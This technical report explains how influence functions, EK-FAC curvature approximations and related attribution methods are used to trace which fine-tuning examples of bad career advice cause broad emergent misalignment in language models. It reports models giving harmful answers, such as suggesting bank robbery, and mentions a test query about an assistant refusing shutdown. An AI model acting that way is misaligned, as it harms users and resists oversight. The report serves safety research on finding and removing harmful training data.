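# Scaling influence functions to trace broad behavioral shifts in fine-tuned language models

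## What influence functions estimate, and the misalignment they are asked to trace

An influence function estimates how a trained model's behavior would change if one of its training examples had carried slightly more or less weight. Frank Hampel introduced the technique in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. For some years researchers applied it only to fairly small networks, because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced that matrix with EK-FAC, an approximation that takes less computation, and computed influences for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, compared with at most 300 million in earlier work.

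Researchers usually apply influence functions to a single passage that a model wrote, looking for the training texts that contributed most to it. Some have recently tried to trace a change in how a model responds across many unrelated questions, which is harder to define. The main case is emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

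### Training, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training lowers the loss, which for a given text is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each of its tokens. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. A training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient.

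Developers pretrain a model on a very large text dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller one, often made up of user requests paired with responses. The fine-tuning loss normally covers only the response, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them.

Fine-tuning every parameter takes a lot of compute and memory. A common alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two small matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 32, this pair, called the LoRA adapter, has 262,144 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the frozen matrix.

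### Emergent misalignment from bad career advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training data other than code can have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several domains, then correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made models broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten quick ways to get money, a model fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

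Wang and colleagues favor the explanation that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already had from pretraining. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many directions or "features", they found one they labeled a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features tied to sarcasm, deception and manipulation that grow in the same way in four open-weight models. A persona shift, in this sense, is a change in the character a model displays across many unrelated prompts, not just in one answer.

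Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 of the 6,000 wrong career-advice answers and held out the other 100. They trained rank-32 adapters for one epoch (one pass through the data). They then asked the model 44 questions ten times each, on subjects such as its wishes as ruler of the world and a pan of burning oil. A second language model scored each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of the answers were rated aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned afterwards. The rate was highest on questions about safety and physical harm, which most resemble requests for advice, but questions about opinions and worldview also drew misaligned answers.

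Searching for harmful content does little to identify which of the 5,900 examples caused the misalignment, because all of them are bad advice by design. WildGuard, a classifier that developers use to catch harmful requests and responses, labels every one of them unsafe. The probabilities behind its labels vary across examples, and Paulo and colleagues found some signal in them. But when the team retrained models on filtered data, ranking examples by these probabilities worked less well than ranking them by influence scores.

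The ten examples with the highest influence scores seem to give more blatantly bad advice than the ten with the lowest. One high-scoring answer tells a digital strategist to avoid courses altogether and post at random on social media, and another advises a person with a gap in their résumé to claim undercover work for an intelligence agency. In one low-scoring example, a software engineer with 14 years' experience asks for advanced courses in agile methods and gets a free beginners' course. Another gives an analyst moving into sales the nearly sensible advice to read about negotiation and practice pitches on friends.

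The evidence is mixed on whether more absurd advice does more harm. Paulo and colleagues had a language model grade the examples for qualities including wrongness and overconfidence, and these two correlated only moderately with influence. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because models fine-tuned on obvious errors gave more absurd replies, which the grader excluded as incoherent. The form of the training data also seems to matter. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while synthetic question-and-answer pairs derived from the same content did.

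### The influence formula

The question is therefore how much less misaligned the model would be if one piece of advice had counted for a little less in training. A researcher could test this by deleting the example and training again. Doing this for 5,900 examples, with the 12 runs per condition that Paulo and colleagues use to average out chance, would take 70,800 training runs, and the effect of one example would probably still be smaller than the noise. Influence functions avoid the retraining by estimating the effect with a derivative.

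Let $L(z_i,\theta)$ be the loss on training example $z_i$ at parameters $\theta$, and suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss over $N$ examples,

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one example, $z_m$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta).$$

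Setting $\epsilon=1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of the example, and $\epsilon=-1/N$ to deleting it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and that must hold for every small value of $\epsilon$:

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0.$$

The next step is to differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$, which appears both as the factor in front of $L$ and inside $\theta^*(\epsilon)$. The result is

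$$\bigl(\nabla^2 J+\epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon))\bigr)\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0.$$

At $\epsilon=0$ the second term inside the large parentheses drops out. What remains there is $H=\nabla^2 J$, the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Solving for the derivative shows how the parameters respond:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

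Few people care about the parameters themselves. Let $f(\theta)$ be a differentiable number that stands for the behavior. By the chain rule, its response to the extra weight is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*),$$

and the predicted change in $f$ is $\epsilon\,\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)$. The vector $\nabla f(\theta^*)$ is the query gradient. For one memorized fact, $f$ can be the log-probability of one sentence. For a persona it has to summarize many answers, because, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, point out, a single string cannot capture every form that a broad trait takes.

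Throughout this report, $f$ increases with the behavior. A positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the behavior and deleting it lowers the behavior. The "most influential" examples are those with the largest positive scores. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., 2026) uses the same convention, with $f$ as the average log-likelihood of a set of target answers. Other work defines $f$ as the loss on a target answer, which flips the signs because a lower loss means more of the behavior.

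To illustrate the formula, suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ and the loss on example $z_i$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-z_i)^2$, so that training returns the average of the data. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for $z_m$ is $\theta^*-z_m$. With $f(\theta)=\theta$, the influence is $z_m-\theta^*$, so an example above the average pulls the average up. If 100 examples average 5 and one of them is 15, the formula predicts that deleting that example lowers the average by 10/100, or 0.1. The true drop is 10/99, about 0.101. The two differ slightly because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line.

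With many parameters, the inverse Hessian divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction, so a gradient component of a given size moves the parameters far where the loss is nearly flat and very little where it curves steeply. Leaving the matrix out gives gradient similarity, the dot product or cosine between the query gradient and the example's gradient, with the same minus sign in front. The dot product is, up to the step size, the change in $f$ after one ordinary gradient step on that example alone. Paulo and colleagues compute the cosine version alongside EK-FAC.

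### Why the Hessian is out of reach

A model with $D$ parameters has a Hessian with $D^2$ entries. For 7 billion parameters, that is about $4.9\times10^{19}$ numbers, or about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each, and the compute needed to invert the matrix grows with $D^3$. Adapters make the problem smaller, but two hundred adapters of the size given above have about 52 million parameters in total, and their Hessian would still fill around 11,000 terabytes.

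The formula uses $H^{-1}$ only in a product with one vector, so a program can compute $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once for the behavior and then take its dot product with each training gradient. Iterative solvers find $H^{-1}\nabla f$ without storing $H$, but Grosse and colleagues note that they often need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC instead approximates the curvature layer by layer, in a form that takes little computation to invert.

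### Which assumptions a short adapter run breaks

The derivation assumes that training has converged to a minimum, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the change in weight is small. Kowal and colleagues state that the usual guarantee of invertibility is a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural network losses are not strictly convex.

A one-epoch run does not meet the convergence assumption. With 5,900 examples in batches of 16, Paulo and colleagues train for about 369 steps and stop because the learning-rate schedule has reached zero. Nothing in that procedure makes the gradient of the average loss reach zero, which is the condition that the derivation differentiates. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (2025) obtains the standard convergence rate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps, but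 only by assuming that the adapters stay bounded in size. It also treats plain gradient descent, whereas Paulo and colleagues use the Adam optimizer. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) got poor results from influence methods on two LoRA-tuned models and listed uncertain convergence among the causes.

The assumption that the Hessian is invertible also fails. The adapter has tens of millions of parameters but only 5,900 training examples, so many settings fit the data about equally well. LoRA adds further redundancy, because replacing $B$ with $BM$ and $A$ with $M^{-1}A$, for any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $M$, leaves the product $BA$, and so the model, unchanged. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature along those directions is zero, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. Practitioners therefore replace it with the Gauss-Newton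 matrix, a related matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and add a positive number, the damping, to every eigenvalue.

These repairs change what the score estimates. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the gap between influence scores and true retraining into five parts. Three dominated: retraining starts afresh while the formula starts from the finished model, damping holds the parameters near their current values, and the network has not converged. For most networks, the errors from the straight-line approximation and from solving the linear system were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that the scores are a good estimate of the finished model's local response, meaning how it would change given extra weight on an example while penalties keep its parameters and predictions close to their present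 values. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) had blamed the straight-line approximation, which was poor for networks without weight decay even on Iris, a tiny classic data set. By Bae and colleagues' account, much of the disagreement disappears when the scores are compared with the local response instead of retraining. That is of limited help to someone who wants to know what retraining would do, and Grosse and colleagues say they did not test how well the local response captures the training effects of ultimate interest.

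The small-perturbation assumption is the only one that holds, as long as a single example changes, because each example has 1/5,900 of the total weight. Deleting a fifth of the data removes 1,180 examples. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports that summing the scores of individual examples tends to underestimate the effect of a group. The ranking of examples can still be accurate if the error is roughly even across them, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

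So the scores need a check that does not depend on the derivation. In a filter-and-retrain test, a researcher removes a method's highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrains the model on the rest, and measures the behavior. If the ranking is accurate, removing the top examples should reduce the behavior more than removing the same number at random, and removing the bottom ones should leave it higher than random removal does. Paulo and colleagues train 12 models for each filter, using four random initializations of the adapters and three orderings of the data.

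## How EK-FAC approximates the curvature of a language model

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. James Martens and Roger Grosse published the uncorrected version, K-FAC, in 2015 to speed up training, and Thomas George and colleagues added the eigenvalue correction in 2018. Grosse and colleagues then used EK-FAC to multiply the inverse of the curvature matrix by the query gradient. The method computes that product using several approximations, each of which adds an assumption.

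### Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix

A language model's parameters affect the loss through the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to every possible next token. Let $y$ be the logits, $\partial y/\partial\theta$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $H_y$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian into two terms,

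$$H=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac{\partial y}{\partial\theta}\Bigr)^{\top}H_y\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial\theta}\Bigr]+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_j\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_j}\,\nabla^2_{\theta}\,y_j\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the left-hand term alone. It keeps the curvature of the loss as the logits move and drops the curvature of the logits as the parameters move. As Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, this amounts to treating the network as a linear function of its parameters near the finished model. The gain is that $G$ never has negative eigenvalues, because the loss is convex in the logits. The price, according to Grosse and colleagues, is that $G$ cannot represent learning in which several weight matrices have to change together,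 as when a model forms an induction head, a circuit that copies patterns from earlier in the text.

For a model that turns logits into probabilities in the usual way, $G$ has a second form that a program can estimate from gradients alone:

$$G=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u\,u^{\top}\bigr],\qquad u=\nabla_\theta\log p(\hat y\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is a text from the training set, but $\hat y$ is a set of next tokens sampled from the model's predictions. Grosse and colleagues call $u$ a pseudo-gradient because it differs from the gradient on the real text. For example, if the model is choosing between two tokens and gives one of them probability 0.9, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit that decides between them is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. Under sampling, the gradient is 0.1 nine times in ten and $-0.9$ once in ten, so its mean square is also 0.09. If the training text always contains the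 likelier token, the real gradients have a mean square of only 0.01. The matrix built from real gradients is called the empirical Fisher matrix, and it approximates the curvature less reliably.

### One block per weight matrix

The next step is to treat the pseudo-gradients of different weight matrices as uncorrelated. Every entry of $G$ that pairs a parameter in one matrix with a parameter in another becomes zero, and what remains is one square block for each matrix. The inverse splits in the same way, so the influence score becomes a sum over layers:

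$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m)\approx-\sum_{\ell}\nabla f_\ell^{\top}\,(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_\ell(z_m).$$

The subscript $\ell$ marks the part for one weight matrix, and $\lambda$ is the damping. Splitting the score by weight matrix also lets researchers see which layers it comes from. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was, on average, spread about evenly across the layers, and that the most abstract connections between query and training text were in the middle layers.

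Grosse and colleagues also computed influence only for the multilayer perceptrons, the sublayers that process each token separately, because these hold most of the parameters. They held the attention sublayers, which move information between tokens, fixed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both parts in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* and found that the perceptrons contribute proportionally more to the estimates, which supports leaving out the attention sublayers in large models.

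The blocks are still far too large to store. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the block has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries.

### The Kronecker product in a 2 by 2 layer

What makes a block manageable is the form of a weight matrix's gradient. Suppose a layer computes $s=Wx$, where $x$ is now the vector of input activations to that layer, and let $g$ be the pseudo-gradient with respect to the output $s$. By the chain rule, the pseudo-gradient with respect to $W$ is $g\,x^{\top}$. With two inputs and two outputs,

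$$g\,x^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}g_1x_1&g_1x_2\\ g_2x_1&g_2x_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Stacking the columns gives the vector $u=(x_1g_1,\;x_1g_2,\;x_2g_1,\;x_2g_2)$, whose entries correspond to the weights $w_{11}$, $w_{21}$, $w_{12}$ and $w_{22}$, in that order. This vector is the Kronecker product $x\otimes g$, formed by replacing each entry of $x$ with that entry times $g$. The layer's block is the average of $u\,u^{\top}=(xx^{\top})\otimes(gg^{\top})$.

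K-FAC replaces the average of this product with the product of two averages:

$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\bigl[xx^{\top}\otimes gg^{\top}\bigr]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]\otimes\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]=C\otimes S.$$

Most papers call the input-activation factor $A$, but that letter already names a LoRA matrix here, so $C$ takes its place. The output-gradient factor is $S$. For the 2 by 2 layer, the approximate block is

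$$C\otimes S=\begin{pmatrix}c_{11}s_{11}&c_{11}s_{12}&c_{12}s_{11}&c_{12}s_{12}\\ c_{11}s_{12}&c_{11}s_{22}&c_{12}s_{12}&c_{12}s_{22}\\ c_{12}s_{11}&c_{12}s_{12}&c_{22}s_{11}&c_{22}s_{12}\\ c_{12}s_{12}&c_{12}s_{22}&c_{22}s_{12}&c_{22}s_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, $C$ and $S$ together have 33.6 million entries in place of $2.8\times10^{14}$.

K-FAC also assumes that input activations are statistically independent of output gradients, and this assumption can fail badly. Suppose two kinds of token occur equally often. For one kind, $x=(2,0)$ and $g=\pm(1,0)$. For the other, $x=(0,1)$ and $g=\pm(0,2)$. Averaging $xx^\top$ and $gg^\top$ gives $C=\mathrm{diag}(2,0.5)$ and $S=\mathrm{diag}(0.5,2)$, so K-FAC estimates the curvatures of $w_{11}$, $w_{21}$, $w_{12}$ and $w_{22}$ as 1, 4, 0.25 and 1. The true values are 2, 0, 0 and 2. K-FAC assigns the most curvature to $w_{21}$,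 which connects the first input to the second output, but that weight has no curvature because the first input is never active when the second output has a nonzero gradient.

### Correcting the eigenvalues and inverting

EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along them again. It starts by diagonalizing both factors, $C=Q_C\Lambda_CQ_C^{\top}$ and $S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^{\top}$, where the columns of $Q_C$ and $Q_S$ are eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of $C\otimes S$ are then the columns of $Q_C\otimes Q_S$. K-FAC would take each eigenvalue to be a product of one eigenvalue of $C$ and one of $S$. EK-FAC instead projects the pseudo-gradients onto each eigenvector and averages the squares:

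$$\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl((Q_C\otimes Q_S)^{\top}u\bigr)_i^{2}\Bigr].$$

There are only as many of these numbers as there are weights, so a program can store them all. In the example, both factors are diagonal, so each eigenvector lies along one of the four weights. The new measurement gives 2, 0, 0 and 2, which is the exact curvature.

EK-FAC is exact in that example only because the true block is diagonal in the basis that $C$ and $S$ provide. EK-FAC always assumes this, but it may not hold in a language model, where the same weight matrix acts on every token. The pseudo-gradient for a whole sequence is therefore a sum of Kronecker products, $u=\sum_t x_t\otimes g_t$. Grosse and colleagues estimate $C$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, but use the full sum when they measure $\Lambda$. Suppose the two tokens above always occur in one sequence and their gradients always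 share a sign. The sum is then $\pm(2,0,0,2)$, and EK-FAC correctly gives $w_{11}$ and $w_{22}$ a curvature of 4 each, but it misses the off-diagonal entries between these two weights, which are also 4. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

Inversion is now simple. Write the layer's part of the query gradient as a matrix $V$ with the same shape as $W$, and arrange the entries of $\Lambda$ in that shape too. Then

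$$(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{vec}(V)\approx\mathrm{vec}\Bigl(Q_S\bigl[(Q_S^{\top}VQ_C)\oslash(\Lambda+\lambda)\bigr]Q_C^{\top}\Bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ stacks the columns of a matrix and $\oslash$ divides entry by entry. The program rotates the gradient into the eigenvector basis, divides each component by its damped curvature, and rotates back. Grosse and colleagues print this formula with the transposes on the opposite matrices, which contradicts their own definition of the eigenvectors. Bao and colleagues place them correctly.

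Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ for each layer to a tenth of the average of $\Lambda$, so $\lambda$ is 0.1 in the example with separate tokens. If the query gradient is 1 for every weight, EK-FAC turns it into about 0.48, 10, 10 and 0.48. The entries of 10 belong to the weights with no curvature, where only the damping keeps the result finite. K-FAC with the same damping would give 0.91, 0.24, 2.9 and 0.91, which shrinks the component for $w_{21}$ to 0.24 when it should be among the largest.

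### The two factors of a LoRA adapter

A LoRA adapter fits the same scheme, because each of its two matrices is a linear layer. The adapted layer computes $s=W_0x+Bh$, where $h=Ax$ is a short vector of length $r$. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant, which one can absorb into $B$.) The matrix $A$ has input $x$ and output $h$. By the chain rule, the pseudo-gradient with respect to $h$ is $B^{\top}g$. The matrix $B$ has input $h$, and the pseudo-gradient at its output is $g$ itself. The trained $A$ and $B$ are fixed while the averages run over the data, so the factors follow directly from those of the frozen layer:

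| Matrix | Input-activation factor | Output-gradient factor |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ ($r\times M$) | $\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]=C$, size $M\times M$ | $\mathbb{E}[B^{\top}gg^{\top}B]=B^{\top}SB$, size $r\times r$ |
| $B$ ($P\times r$) | $\mathbb{E}[Axx^{\top}A^{\top}]=ACA^{\top}$, size $r\times r$ | $\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]=S$, size $P\times P$ |

Here $M$ and $P$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the frozen layer. For a rank of 32 and a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, each adapter matrix has a 32 by 32 factor, a 4,096 by 4,096 factor, and 131,072 corrected eigenvalues.

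This form has two weaknesses. First, the factor $B^{\top}SB$ grows with the square of $B$, and LoRA training normally starts with $B$ at zero, which makes the block for $A$ zero. Second, doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model unchanged but quadruples the curvature of $A$ and quarters that of $B$. A single damping value for both matrices would therefore weigh them differently depending on how training happened to divide the scale between them.

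The other weakness comes from treating $A$ and $B$ as separate layers. Along an adapter's redundant directions, a change in $B$ offsets a change in $A$. For example, adding $BN$ to $B$ offsets subtracting $NA$ from $A$, for a small $r$ by $r$ matrix $N$. The separate blocks have no entries for this cancellation, so EK-FAC adds the curvature of the two changes and has positive curvature where the model has none. Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested EK-FAC on adapters, so their accuracy results do not measure this error.

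An adapter's curvature also covers only the fine-tuning data. To trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its pretraining data, Bao and colleagues apply two inverse curvature matrices in a row, one for each stage of training. They connect the stages by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values, and after fine-tuning they add a penalty on the distance from those values. This method beat the ordinary one-stage formula on their benchmark for tracing facts. Their derivation is for fine-tuning that updates every parameter.

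### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues gave a formal definition to the local response that influence scores estimate. Let $\theta^s$ be the final parameters, converged or not. They define a new training objective around them,

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon\,L(z_m,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

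and call the way its solution moves with $\epsilon$ the proximal Bregman response function. The last term is the proximal part, and it penalizes moving the parameters. The term $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between the loss at the new logits $y$ and a straight-line prediction of that loss from the old logits $y^s$:

$$D_i=L(y)-L(y^s)-\nabla_yL(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s).$$

For a language model's loss, the label cancels out of this expression. $D_i$ is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new predictions from the old ones, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

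When $\epsilon=0$, the solution is exactly $\theta^s$, since both penalties are zero there and positive elsewhere. The gradient condition that the influence derivation needs thus holds even if training stopped early. The second derivative of the divergence terms at $\theta^s$ is exactly $G$, because the gradient of $D_i$ with respect to the logits is zero at that point and the second term of the Hessian disappears. Differentiating as before gives

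$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^s).$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix and the damping both follow from the new objective, so they are no longer repairs to a formula that doesn't apply. In this objective, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull toward the finished model.

In the one-parameter model that learns an average, this answer differs from retraining. Suppose training stops at $\theta^s=4$, short of the true average of 5, and we delete the example with value 15 from the 100 training examples. With $\lambda=0.1$, the influence formula predicts a change of $-0.1$ in the parameter, and solving the new objective exactly gives $-0.101$. Retraining to the minimum without that example would end at 4.9, above 4, because finishing the training moves the parameter more than deleting the example does.

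Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC against this quantity rather than against the results of retraining. On small problems, including handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, they optimized the new objective with the Adam optimizer until it converged. For each of ten test examples, they correlated the resulting responses with influence scores for 500 random training examples. They compared EK-FAC with the gradient dot product and with LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang had used. EK-FAC and LiSSA both beat the dot product on every task, and EK-FAC about matched LiSSA in much less time.

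They repeated the test on a language model with 810 million parameters and five queries, including an assistant's refusal to be shut down and a sentence about measuring inflation. The ordering was the same, but the reference solution was weaker, because running many Adam steps only approximates the solution for a model of that size.

They also ranked 100,000 training sequences for some of these queries. For the inflation query, 36 of the top 50 sequences under EK-FAC contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation", compared with 10 of 50 under the dot product. The dot product's top result for inflation was a glossary of car damage, and its top result for the shutdown query was a spoken tutorial for a craft project. These examples suggest that the curvature correction removes irrelevant text. But Grosse and colleagues' own results for larger models suggest that shared words are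 a weak test of influence, because the most influential sequences often shared a theme with the query but few words.

### Accuracy against retraining

To measure how well scores predict retraining, researchers commonly use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, often half of it each, retrain the model on every subset and measure the behavior $f$. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and measurements,

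$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Bigl(\bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{M},\;\bigl\{f(\theta(S_j))\bigr\}_{j=1}^{M}\Bigr),$$

which compares only the order of the subsets. A score of 1 means that the method puts them in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means that it does no better than chance. Researchers average the LDS over many queries, and sometimes average each measurement over several retrainings to reduce noise.

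Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report such a test in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source data attribution library from the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They retrained it 400 times and traced 50 test passages with four methods. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
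|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

EK-FAC's scores predict the effects of retraining only weakly. TrackStar, another influence-function method, estimates curvature from the empirical Fisher matrix and compresses each layer's gradient to 1,024 numbers so that it can handle very large data sets. Quirke and colleagues attribute TrackStar's lower accuracy to that compression.

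EK-FAC could still find the most harmful examples even if its LDS is low. The LDS depends on the sum of all the scores in a subset, so a single badly scaled outlier can spoil it, as Wang and colleagues note. A filter-and-retrain test depends only on which examples rank at the top or bottom. The 50 queries were also single passages, not summaries of a broad trait.

The two leading methods follow the training run itself, while EK-FAC looks only at the finished model. Let $w_m$ be the weight on example $z_m$, normally 1, and suppose that training takes $T$ steps of plain gradient descent with learning rates $\eta_k$ and batches of $b$ examples. Differentiating every step in turn gives

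$$\frac{d\theta_T}{dw_m}=-\sum_{k\,:\,z_m\in\text{batch }k}\frac{\eta_k}{b}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta_k).$$

Each time the example appears, its gradient at that step shifts the parameters, and every later step multiplies the shift by a factor $I-\eta H$. The example's total effect is the sum of these shifts at the end of training. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, computes the exact derivative for the optimizer used in training by backpropagating through the whole run. It doesn't assume that training converged or that the curvature has a particular form, and its only systematic error comes from using a linear approximation to predict the effect of removing many examples at once. SOURCE, which Juhan Bae and colleagues published in 2024, approximates the sum by dividing the run into a few segments, typically three,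 and treating the gradient and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the sum is then roughly $(G+\tfrac{1}{\eta K}I)^{-1}$ times the average gradient, which is an influence function with a damping of $1/(\eta K)$. SOURCE therefore corrects for unfinished training, but it calculates this expression with EK-FAC and so inherits EK-FAC's errors about curvature.

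MAGIC's score of 0.983 has a narrow meaning because its derivative belongs to one particular run, with one starting point and one order of batches. Bergson can remove examples by setting their loss to zero, which leaves the batch order and composition unchanged. This kind of retraining test suits a method that follows the run step by step, but retraining with another random seed is a different test.

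MAGIC also works with adapters. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with rank-32 adapters on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to hazardous biology, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most helped it on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. They did not run EK-FAC on the same task, but they advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. MAGIC and SOURCE both need intermediate training states. Most developers of open models release only the final parameters, so researchers cannot apply these methods to the pretraining of those models, but they can apply them to fine-tuning they do themselves, as in the work on bad career advice.

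### ASTRA

Influence estimates computed with EK-FAC can differ from the results of retraining for two reasons. EK-FAC may approximate $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ poorly, or the influence formula may predict the effect of retraining poorly even with an exact inverse. Wang and colleagues' ASTRA algorithm reduces the error in the inverse but doesn't change the formula.

An iterative solver looks for the vector $v$ that satisfies $(G+\lambda I)v=\nabla f$. It starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly:

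$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\alpha\bigl[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,v_k-\nabla f\bigr].$$

The matrix $\tilde G_k$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix for a random batch of data. The bracketed term averages to zero once $v_k$ is the correct solution, and the update requires no assumptions about layers or Kronecker products. LiSSA repeats this update and averages the results. It needs many steps because the step size $\alpha$ has to be small enough for the direction of highest curvature, which makes progress slow in directions of low curvature. For example, if the largest damped curvature is 1 and another direction has curvature 0.001, then with $\alpha$ near 1, 37% of the error in the flatter direction remains after 1,000 steps.

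ASTRA multiplies the bracket by EK-FAC's approximate inverse, a technique called preconditioning:

$$v_{k+1}=v_k-\alpha\,(G_{\text{EK-FAC}}+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\bigl[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,v_k-\nabla f\bigr].$$

If EK-FAC were exact, the error would shrink at the same rate in every direction. Starting from $v_0=0$ with $\alpha=1$ and $\tilde\lambda=\lambda$, the first step returns the EK-FAC answer, so later steps can be seen as corrections to it. In practice, Wang and colleagues start from the EK-FAC answer and take smaller steps. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps on the small problems where they tracked convergence, and they ran it for 300 steps on GPT-2. Each query needs its own run of the solver, but all queries share the EK-FAC factors.

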